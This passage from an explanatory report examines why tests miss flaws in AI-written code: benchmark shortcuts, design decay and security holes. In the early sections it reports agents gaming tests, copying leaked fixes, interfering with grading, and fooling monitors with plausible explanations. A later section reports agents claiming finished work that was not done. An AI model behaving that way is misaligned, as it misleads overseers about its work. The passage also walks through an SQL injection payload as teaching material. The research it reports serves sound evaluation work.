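Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate on the contest problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving agents an explicit way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average rate from 33% to 38%.

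All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The situation is common because ordinary benchmarks contain tests that accidentally reject correct work. If developers train a model on such a task, honest attempts get no reward, and any reward goes to attempts that passed the test some other way.

### Fixes the model already had

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the original fixes are public too. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of these fixes, which suggests the fixes were in their training data. When such a model resolves a task, the result doesn't show whether it worked out the fix or reproduced a memorized one.

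Agents with access to the right files or to the internet can also find the fix during the task. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent passed without solving the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record shows that the agent knowingly took a specific shortcut and that the shortcut affected the grade. AI models made these judgments. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 39 runs and agreed with each other on 31, and the AI verdicts matched theirs on those 31.

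The highest rates were on SWE-bench Pro, where most violations involved a copy of the original fix that remained within the agent's reach.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
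| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate exceeded 13%.

The models in the table did not all work under the same conditions, so their apparent decline and sudden improvement may not be real. Some may have had access to the internet or to old versions of the code when others did not. Luo and colleagues therefore don't credit the recent drop to better-behaved models. The two older OpenAI models also passed every task in the sample, which suggests that it contained only tasks they were known to pass. These rates may therefore not hold for the whole benchmark.

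The drop for Anthropic's models came with a lower score. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed in this comparison, and Fable 5 had used a shortcut on 12 of those 13. Those 12 passes were weak evidence that Fable 5 could do the work.

GPT-5.1 Codex had few violations, but another 28% of its passes were unearned, with no evidence of a deliberate shortcut. The tests may have accepted poor work in those cases.

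### A filter and a monitor

When developers use tests for training, unearned passes affect the next model as well as the score. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models deal with this. They want a check to meet three requirements:

- **Scalability:** it is cheap enough to run on the scale that training needs.
- **Faithfulness:** it reflects what the user wants and not some narrower substitute.
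- **Robustness:** its verdicts stay accurate on unusual programs and under pressure from a model that is learning to satisfy it.

In their view, most checks meet only two of these. Tests can check many attempts and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges can also check many attempts and can consider more, but a model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't read millions of attempts.

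The Qwen team's first measure is a filter for training tasks. An AI agent explores each project, reads the tests, and judges whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests match them. The team compared the agent's judgments with human labels, using a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The version that best judged whether tests matched instructions scored 81 on that question and 91 on clarity.

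Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved, which fits OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified. In a training experiment, filtering out the faulty tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

The filter can't stop an agent from taking a shortcut on a sound task. The team had already removed many of the known opportunities, and it then checked which questionable behaviours still went along with passing. Overall, 60% of runs passed. Runs that interfered with the tests or the grading program did worse than that, at 47% and 41%. Runs that retrieved an existing solution were rare, at 4.3% of the total, but 72% of them passed. (Agents may resort to some of these behaviours because a task is hard, so the figures don't show what the behaviour itself contributed.)

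The team's second measure is therefore a monitor that reads the record of each run during training and reduces the reward when it detects a shortcut. The table gives the average results on three SWE-bench benchmarks, with the total added.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Exploited passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

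Ranked by passes alone, the monitored model would have been almost eight points behind the other model, even though the monitored model had far more clean passes. In the unmonitored training run, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of clean passes fell sharply.

The clean passes may include shortcuts that the monitor didn't recognise, because a pass counts as "exploited" only if it triggers the monitor. The model had been trained to avoid triggering that same monitor, so an independent check would have been better evidence. The rise in clean passes also doesn't show that the model became a better programmer by 20 points. Some of the gain may come from tasks where the model had previously looked up a fix that it might have been able to write.

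### Whether any check can last

Hiding the tests is the usual remedy for fitting, and it works well. In ImpossibleBench, it brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero. Agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they no longer had test results to work from. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the feedback, though agents could still take shortcuts that don't require changing the tests.

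Hidden tests can't show whether an agent remembered or found a correct fix instead of working it out. They also stop being an independent check once developers use them for selection. A model in training may never see the tests, but if its reward depends on them, training still favours whatever passes. SpecBench's hidden suite is informative partly because it was not used to choose the programs.

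AI monitors can detect some of the shortcuts that tests miss. Zhong and colleagues gave monitors the records of runs that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of these runs on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted Claude's explanation about compatibility. If a monitor misses half of the shortcuts, training can still reward that half, so the monitor has the same weakness as an imperfect test suite.

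The Qwen team tries to deal with this by updating the monitor during training. At intervals, an AI reviewer reads a new sample of runs, especially those that passed, and adds any recurring shortcut to the list. The team argues that this work can never end, because every check only approximates what somebody wants, and people often can't say what they want until a bad result reveals an omission. Stronger models find more of the cases where the check differs from what people want, so the team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve.

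In support, *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. This is weaker support than it sounds, because developers don't have to judge every possible program. They can accept only programs that come with a proof, and a sound proof checker doesn't become less reliable as models improve. The specification that a program is proved against can still be wrong, like the one in VeriContest that accepted a list position of −9. The practical half of the argument is stronger, since most software has no complete specification.

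Repairing a particular weakness works, at least for a while. Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks in which agents had reached information they were not meant to have. In one task, three models had found the same material in three different places. Blocking any one address would have done little, so the researchers cut off internet access. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one attempt passed, but it was an honest pass, which showed that the task was still possible.

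Another of their repairs blocked the route an agent had used, and replaying the agent's steps confirmed that it was closed. But a second copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed that copy, no attempt found the test, and one passed without cheating. Three tasks are a small sample, but this case shows why a repair needs testing with new attempts as well as a replay of the old one.

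The same paper describes a more systematic project, in which one AI agent looks for ways to cheat a benchmark, a second fixes the flaws that the first exploits, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. On one benchmark, the attacker's success rate fell from 62% to 0%. This is good evidence that the repaired benchmark resists the attacks this agent could devise, but weaker evidence that it would resist those of a stronger agent.

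Programming contests avoid much of this trouble because setters write new problems for each event, whereas developers test one model after another on the same coding benchmark tasks.

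## How maintainability and design escape tests

An agent can pass fair tests without cheating and still leave code that is hard to change. The difficulty falls on whoever changes the program next, perhaps years later. Some researchers therefore judge a design by asking an agent or a person to make the next change, or by tracking what happens to merged code.

### One tax rule or five copies

Suppose a shop adds 20% sales tax to its prices. Its program needs the taxed price in five places: the basket, the invoice, the emailed receipt, refunds and the monthly sales report. One version of the program keeps the rule in a single function, which all five places call:

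```
def with_tax(price):
    return price * 1.20
```

The other version has no shared tax function. Five parts of the program each calculate the tax separately, and the rule is not always written in the same form. The suite has one test for each part, which checks that an item priced at 100 comes to 120. Both versions pass all five tests, and no other test of their output could distinguish them, because they behave identically.

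Then the government raises the tax to 22%. In the version with one function, a programmer changes 1.20 to 1.22. All five tests fail because they still expect 120, so the programmer changes the expected result in each to 122.

In the version with five copies, the programmer searches the code for "1.20" and changes every copy that turns up.

| Place | Form of the copied rule | Does the search find it? | Result for an item priced at 100 |
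|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | `price * 1.20` | yes | 122 |
| Invoice | `price * 1.20` | yes | 122 |
| Receipt | `price * 1.20` | yes | 122 |
| Refund | `price + price / 5` | no | 120 |
| Monthly report | `price * 120 / 100` | no | 120 |

Suppose a program has its tax rate written in five places. When the rate rises from 20% to 22%, a programmer updates three of the copies but overlooks the ones used for refunds and the monthly report. Three tests fail, the programmer updates them, and the whole suite passes again. But a customer who pays 122 now gets only 120 back, and the monthly report is wrong too. The tests for refunds and the report don't catch these errors because they also still contain the old rate. The five copies were a weakness from the start, but no test of the program's output could have revealed it before the tax changed.

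A single copy isn't always right either. Someone who paid 120 in December and returns the item in January should get 120 back, but the version with one function refunds 122. The refund should have used the amount the customer paid. Charging and refunding only seemed to follow the same rule because the rate had never changed. Whether a design is good depends partly on which changes come later, so a programmer who chooses one has to guess what those changes will be.

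### Extending human code and agent code

An experiment doesn't have to wait years for the next change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave agents the same follow-up task on human code and on agent code. Their method, CodeThread, turned 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks into two steps each:

1. The researchers emptied the functions that the task concerned, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent received a description of what was missing and wrote the functions again. The agent's version had to pass the project's existing tests but still fail the tests for the benchmark's issue, just as the human original did.
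2. The same agent then tried to resolve the benchmark's issue twice, once starting from the human original and once from its own version. The benchmark's usual tests graded both attempts.

Four models took part. The table shows how much their success rate changed, in percentage points, when they built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks where all four models had completed the first step. (The counts of 99, 32 and 259 tasks follow from the published percentages.)

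| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The results from the small benchmarks mean little. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench reflects two tasks, Claude's gain there reflects one, and every gap on SWE-bench Multilingual reflects a single task. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% to 32.0%, two other models lost about 7 points, and GPT-5's score hardly changed.

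Across all the tasks, including those that not every model shared, agents succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other in 454 cases. They succeeded on the human version in 64.3% of these cases, a split of roughly 292 to 162. Each attempt ran only once, and agents' results vary between runs, so chance probably produced many of these cases, but chance alone would split them about evenly.

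The average drop was about 8 points on refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and about 4 points on bug fixes.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would work. Four standard measures of complexity and size, taken on the first-step code, did not help. These included cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a run can take through a function. A better predictor was whether the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human version. For instance, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human function would stop with an error. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would work were 1.83 times as high.

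Failure there was also more common with longer follow-up patches on agent code and with easier tasks, but all these features together explained only a small part of the results. An AI judge examined individual failures on agent code and traced the failed test to a difference in input or error handling in only about a fifth of them.

The two tax programs behave identically, but these two versions behaved differently in cases that no test covered, even though both had passed the same tests. Different error handling is not quite the same as poor design, so some of the later failures may come from a mistake that the first tests missed rather than from code that was hard to change.

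The comparison may also favour human code. The follow-up tests came from people fixing the human version, and the models may have seen some of those fixes in training. An agent that remembers a fix can apply it directly to the human code but has to adapt it to agent code. Agent code probably makes later work harder for agents, at least on larger tasks, but CodeThread can't show how much of the gap is due to design.

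It also does not cover human programmers, because an agent always made the second change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended that code without AI. Whether the first participant had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second change took or to the quality of the resulting code.

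This is direct evidence that AI-assisted code isn't much harder to maintain, and it measures human effort, which benchmarks don't. But it covers only one application, and people were directing the assistants. An agent working alone may leave code that a person would have tidied up.

### Many changes in a row

A weakness that costs little in one change may cost more after several. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents extend their own programs repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps, called checkpoints. (An earlier version, which TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes, had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, so its results differ.)

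One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add two more programming languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then another three languages. At each checkpoint the agent receives its code from the previous one and the new requirements, which describe only the program's external behavior. An agent that wrote its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add to them.

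None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint also reruns the tests from all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. But agents also got worse when judged only on the core tests, which cover behaviour the requirements explicitly mention. They passed these at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end.

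Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The total is 400, so erosion is 200 / 400 = 0.5. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, raising it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 0.64.

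The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 human-run Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches instead of writing one helper function.

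The averages differ so much that the gap is probably real. The growth rates are harder to compare because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a human step is a sampled commit (a saved set of changes) in a project that may be huge.

It is less clear that these measures capture what makes code hard to change. A prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid made the code much cleaner by both measures.

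| Model | Erosion without and with the prompt | Verbosity without and with the prompt | Checkpoints fully passed without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.31 | 11.2%, 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.24 | 10.7%, 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.21 | 14.8%, 9.2% |

With the prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion was lower than the human average. If erosion were a large part of why agents fail at later checkpoints, more than halving it should have helped, yet GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints than before. The prompt may have had costs of its own that hid a benefit, since it gave the agent something else to attend to. Still, this fits the finding of Patel and colleagues that complexity measures did not predict which code an agent could extend. (The code also still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next, except with GPT-5.4.)

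Both measures would probably miss the five copies of the tax rule, because each copy is a single line in a simple function and two don't resemble the rest.

### Tests of structure

A programmer who knows what a good design looks like for a particular task can write a check for it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 21 small C++ programs in *Needle in the Repo*. Each program comes with a change request, ordinary tests of behaviour, and a check of the code's structure. The agent sees only the program and the request.

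In one case, the program can already filter a list, and the task is to let users type a filter as text, such as "status=open, priority=3". A good solution converts the text into the form that the existing filter code accepts. A shortcut is to write a second set of rules for reading and checking filters, which somebody must then keep consistent with the first. The structural check looks for signs of the shortcut, such as new code that does its own conversion of text to numbers.

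Zhu and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and setup on the 21 programs, for 483 results. On average, 36.2% passed both kinds of check, and the best combination reached 57.1%. The average pass rate was 53.5% on single changes but 20.6% on cases with several changes in a row.

These scores reflect ordinary mistakes as well as poor design. Roughly half of the 483 results failed the behaviour tests, and those failures account for most of the low average. In another 64, the code passed every behaviour test and failed only the structural check. Those 64 are 13.3% of all results, or about 27% of those that passed the behaviour tests. The scores for particular kinds of design problem, such as 4.3% for keeping parts of a program independent, are based on very few programs.

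Structural checks, like tests of behaviour, can reject reasonable code. In one case, a function that adds two numbers has to work for four numeric types. C++ allows a single definition that covers every type, but 17 of the 23 combinations wrote a separate one-line definition for each. The check failed them on the grounds that each new type would need another copy. That matters if more types are likely, but a reviewer might well accept the copies if the program will only ever need four.

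The check for duplicated filter code also relies on matching bits of text, which works only because the researchers designed the program and the check together. It would be unreliable on an unfamiliar project.

Telling agents which structure to use doesn't solve the problem either. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which adding structural requirements to a task, such as fixed layers, lowered agents' test pass rate by an average of 27 percentage points. It also cites a study in which a model followed the intended architecture more closely when given a written description of it. Agents can use such guidance, but following it while keeping the program correct is harder than doing either alone.

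### When each request takes hours

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used much larger changes and newer models. Its benchmark has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, 574 steps in total, and an agent gets two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs Lua 5.1 code, then upgrades it release by release to Lua 5.5. Each step starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one. To keep the grading fair, the researchers relied where possible on material that exists independently of the benchmark, such as official specifications and their test suites.

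Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing of the nine models, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. Tasks that required version upgrades were the hardest, with 2.9% of attempts across all models succeeding.

The rate for whole tasks is low partly because the chances of passing each step multiply. If an agent had a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, it would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time. The actual rate is far higher because passes cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

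Poor early work could cause this clustering, since a bug or an awkward design carries over into the next step. But some tasks are hard throughout, which would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require giving an agent a correct program at each step and checking whether it then did better. The paper lists this experiment as future work.

The failure analysis in Multi-step SWE doesn't point to design in particular. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no problem, usually with plenty of time left. Agents often stopped when their own tests passed, but those tests repeated the agents' misunderstandings of the specification. Multi-step SWE is therefore good evidence about whether agents can keep a growing program working, but much weaker evidence about maintainability, which is only one of the things that affect whether the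 program keeps working.

### What happens to agent code after a merge

Benchmark authors choose which later changes the code must support. The evidence against agents is weaker for merged code, which has to support whatever its users and maintainers turn out to need.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan then counted how many of the merged pull requests were reverted (undone by a later change) within 90 days.

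| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, which counts against the idea that agent code as such is much worse. But tasks were not randomly assigned to agents and people, so Codex may have had easier ones. The method also identifies reverts from the commit messages of later changes to the same file, so it can miss some reverts and may count others that undid a different change.

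Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage could come from the size of its pull requests. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the human one changed 52, so two or three later commits to each file would give rates of about 0.5 and 5.

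Other studies measure how long each added line survives before someone changes or deletes it, and their results conflict. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) describe one study that found human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent it covered, and another that found no significant difference. To test whether differences in method explained the conflict, they analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to follow lines or whole pull requests and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

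For agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, the analysis choices affected the size of the result but almost never its direction. These agents' code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result itself depended on the choices. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents changed Devin's lines sooner than human lines when each line counted as separate evidence. Only 3 of the 22 found this after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, as when one commit deletes a 2,000-line file. Comparisons within the same project found no difference.

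Even a perfect measure of how long code survives would be an ambiguous sign of its quality. Code may last because it is well designed, because nobody needs it, or because it is so convoluted that everyone is afraid to change it. Code may also change often because it is easy to extend. In the shop's program, programmers would edit the line with the tax rate in the single function whenever the rate changed, while the overlooked copies in the refund and the report would survive.

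Researchers can also search merged code for known signs of trouble. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found 484,606 issues in AI-written commits. Of these, 89.1% were code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor structure without being bugs. Of the issues they tracked, 24.2% were still present in the latest version of the code. These totals mean little without a count for comparable human work. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study of Java projects that found no change in the number of architectural smells, which concern how the parts of a program fit together, after the projects adopted agents.

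The field studies and the benchmarks don't necessarily conflict. In real projects, people choose which jobs to give an agent and reject some of what it produces, often because of code quality, so the agent code that gets merged is better than agents' output overall. Ninety days may also be too short to reveal design problems that only matter when a requirement changes. A shop's tax rate, for example, might stay the same for ten years.

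### Later changes as a delayed test of design

Asking programmers or agents to make a later change to the code tests its design. Unlike complexity scores and structural checks, this test doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about what good code looks like. If they consistently find one version harder to extend than another, that version is less maintainable for them, however tidy it appears.

But the result depends on which change comes next. A new tax rate reveals the difference between the two versions of the shop's program, but a new invoice logo would not. A fair comparison therefore needs several changes, and someone has to decide which ones are likely. It also needs repeated attempts, because a single success or failure may be luck.

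Maintainability also depends on who makes the change. An agent that can read the whole program in a minute might find all five copies of a tax rule, while a person in a hurry would stop at three. A person who has worked at the shop for years might know about the other two without looking. This difference may partly explain the apparent disagreement between CodeThread and Borg and colleagues.

A verdict of pass or fail also hides effort. Two programmers may both complete a change, one in ten minutes and the other in two days. Borg and colleagues measured time for this reason, and Orlanski and colleagues recorded that the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end. (Some of that increase may come from harder requirements and not from worse code.)

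The later change also needs its own tests, which can miss errors as any tests can. The shop's suite passed even though the programmer had missed two copies of the tax rule. An experiment graded by that suite would have scored the code with five copies as highly as the code with a single function. It would have shown the difference only if someone had written new tests for the new rate in every place that uses it.

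The largest drawback is the delay, because a project has to decide whether to merge a patch before anyone knows what the next change will be. CodeThread shows that developers could try out a few likely changes first, but this takes far more work than running a test suite, and someone still has to think of those changes. An experienced maintainer who sees the tax rule in five places can ask for one function instead, because she has seen tax rates change before.

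## How security flaws escape tests

Poor design does its damage when somebody has to change the code, but a security flaw can do damage as soon as somebody enters the input that triggers it. Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, so they use inputs that those users might plausibly enter. A secure program must never produce a forbidden result, even on an input that an attacker constructs on purpose. If a program goes wrong on one input in a million, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker who finds that input can enter it every time.

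### A search form that passes every test

Suppose an online shop lets signed-in customers search their past orders by product name. The program fetches the orders from a database with a query, a command in the language SQL, which it builds by joining pieces of text:

```
query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = " + customer
         + " AND product = '" + text + "'")
```

When customer 7 types "lamp", the query ends with `customer = 7 AND product = 'lamp'`, and the database returns that customer's lamp orders. But suppose customer 7 types `' OR '1'='1` instead. The database then receives this:

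```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 7 AND product = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first apostrophe the customer typed ends the product name, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. It now looks for orders that either belong to customer 7 and have no product name, or meet the condition 1 = 1. Every order meets that condition, so the form lists every customer's orders. Programmers call this attack SQL injection.

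The usual remedy is a parameterised query, which has question marks where the values belong:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?",
           (customer, text))
```

The program passes the command and the values separately, so nothing in a value can become part of the command. The attacker's text is then only a product name, and it matches no order.

| Customer 7 types | Joined text | Parameterised query | In the functional tests? |
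|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | own lamp orders | own lamp orders | yes |
| kettle (never ordered) | nothing | nothing | yes |
| `' OR '1'='1` | everyone's orders | nothing | no |

The functional tests give the same results before and after the repair. A search for "men's boots" would have made the first version fail because of the apostrophe, so a suite that happened to include such a search would have exposed the flaw. If customers search by order number, ordinary searches would not expose it. The query needs no quotation marks around the number, so an attacker can type `0 OR 1=1`.

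### Scoring the same program twice

A known attack is easy to turn into a test, for example by entering the third row of the table and checking that nothing comes back. Several benchmarks run such security tests alongside functional tests on the same program. Both are necessary, since a program that does nothing would pass every security test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, points out that the usual correctness benchmarks, including SWE-bench, do not check other qualities.

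Early research measured whether AI-written code was secure, but not whether it worked. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. Copilot was then a new autocomplete tool for programmers, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote 119 short tasks in five programming languages for *CWEval*. Each task involves something risky, such as sending a visitor to a web address that a user supplied, but never mentions security. They also wrote two working solutions to each task, one secure and one insecure, which shows that the flaw is possible and that a programmer can avoid it without losing any function. GPT-4o wrote working code 80.8% of the time, and code that was both working and secure 50.2% of the time.

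BaxBench has larger tasks, in which a model writes the whole server side of a web application. It covers 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. Experts' attacks are then run against the programs that pass the functional tests. The attacks succeed against around half of those programs, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026).

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real Python projects. A human programmer had written each feature insecurely, and somebody later repaired it. One AI agent deleted the feature from the version before the repair, and another wrote a request describing only what the feature should do. The functional tests came from the old version and the security tests from the repair. The researchers kept a task only if the old code passed the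 functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also rewrote security tests that depended on details of the human repair.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, the newest of these benchmarks. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks of different sizes: filling in the affected functions, rewriting the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Many of the security tests that came with its public cases only searched the code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. Five security experts replaced these tests with ones that carry out an attack, then confirmed that vulnerable code still failed with the repair pasted in as a comment.

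The table gives one result from each study except BaxBench, with the last column calculated from the two before it. It includes a 2026 rerun of CWEval by Santos de Moura and colleagues, and the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a public ranking by the security company Endor Labs that extends an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes.

| Benchmark | Model | Worked | Worked and was secure | Share of working programs that were insecure |
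|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, 2025 | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% |
| CWEval, 2026 rerun | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 with Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure score on LSCBench, at 25.1%. It handled a vulnerability securely at all three task sizes in only about 12% of cases, so one secure answer is weak evidence that a model understands the danger.

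These figures show that passing the functional tests is poor evidence of security on tasks like those in SusVibes and LSCBench. Both benchmarks contain only features that somebody had already built insecurely, and LSCBench favoured the hardest for its public cases, so the figures don't imply that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. They also can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because every original human version fails the security tests, which is why the feature was included.

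### Flaws that look like working code

In one LSCBench task, the agent has to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives of files in YAML, a text format for storing data. Kimi K3 wrote the service, tested it with 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault with damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used its library's standard YAML reader, which creates whatever kinds of object a file specifies, so whoever writes the file gains some control over what the program does. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe reader and passed all the tests.

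A security flaw can also lie in something other than the output, such as response time. One SusVibes task concerns the Django function that checks passwords. Checking a password is deliberately slow, and Django does equally slow work for accounts with no usable password so that every refusal takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version refused these accounts immediately. The refusal is correct, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist.

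Security tests therefore have to check more than the returned value. The tests in CWEval also measure running time, detect invalid use of memory, and check whether an attack has altered stored data.

### Static analysis and fuzzing

A security test repeats an attack that somebody has thought of. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it needs no attack input. For example, an analyser can follow a customer's text from a search form into a database query that the code builds by joining strings, and warn about it even if no test runs that line.

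A static analyser's rules describe patterns in code, but programmers can write the same mistake in many ways. Suppose a site should send visitors only to addresses at example.com. Code that checks whether the address ends in "example.com" also accepts "evilexample.com". Peng and colleagues examined a rule that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, uses to find this kind of mistake. The rule caught two insecure functions, missed two that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%.

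Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes or other faults. It suits languages such as C, where a program that reads past the end of a list may crash or reveal whatever is next in memory. Programmers often add a tool that stops the program at the first invalid use of memory, so nobody has to specify the right output for each input. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has found enough of these flaws for researchers to build benchmarks from them. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues drew 105 tasks from 41 OSS-Fuzz projects. Each task recreates the situation in which a human developer introduced a vulnerability.

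A fuzzer that typed random text into the shop's search form would soon hit an apostrophe and get a database error, which is a useful clue. It would not notice a list of other people's orders, because that looks like any other successful search. Somebody has to tell it that every order on the page must belong to the person who is signed in. (That is a property in the sense of property-based testing, and with enough work a programmer could prove it for all inputs.)

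### Permissions and trust

Now suppose the shop uses the parameterised query, but the customer's browser sends the customer number with each search. An attacker changes 7 to 8 and gets customer 8's orders. The query is sound, nothing crashes, and a static analyser would probably not flag it. The mistake is in the design, because the program accepts the customer number from outside a trust boundary, which separates what the shop controls from what a visitor can alter. The program should have taken the number from the server's record of who signed in.

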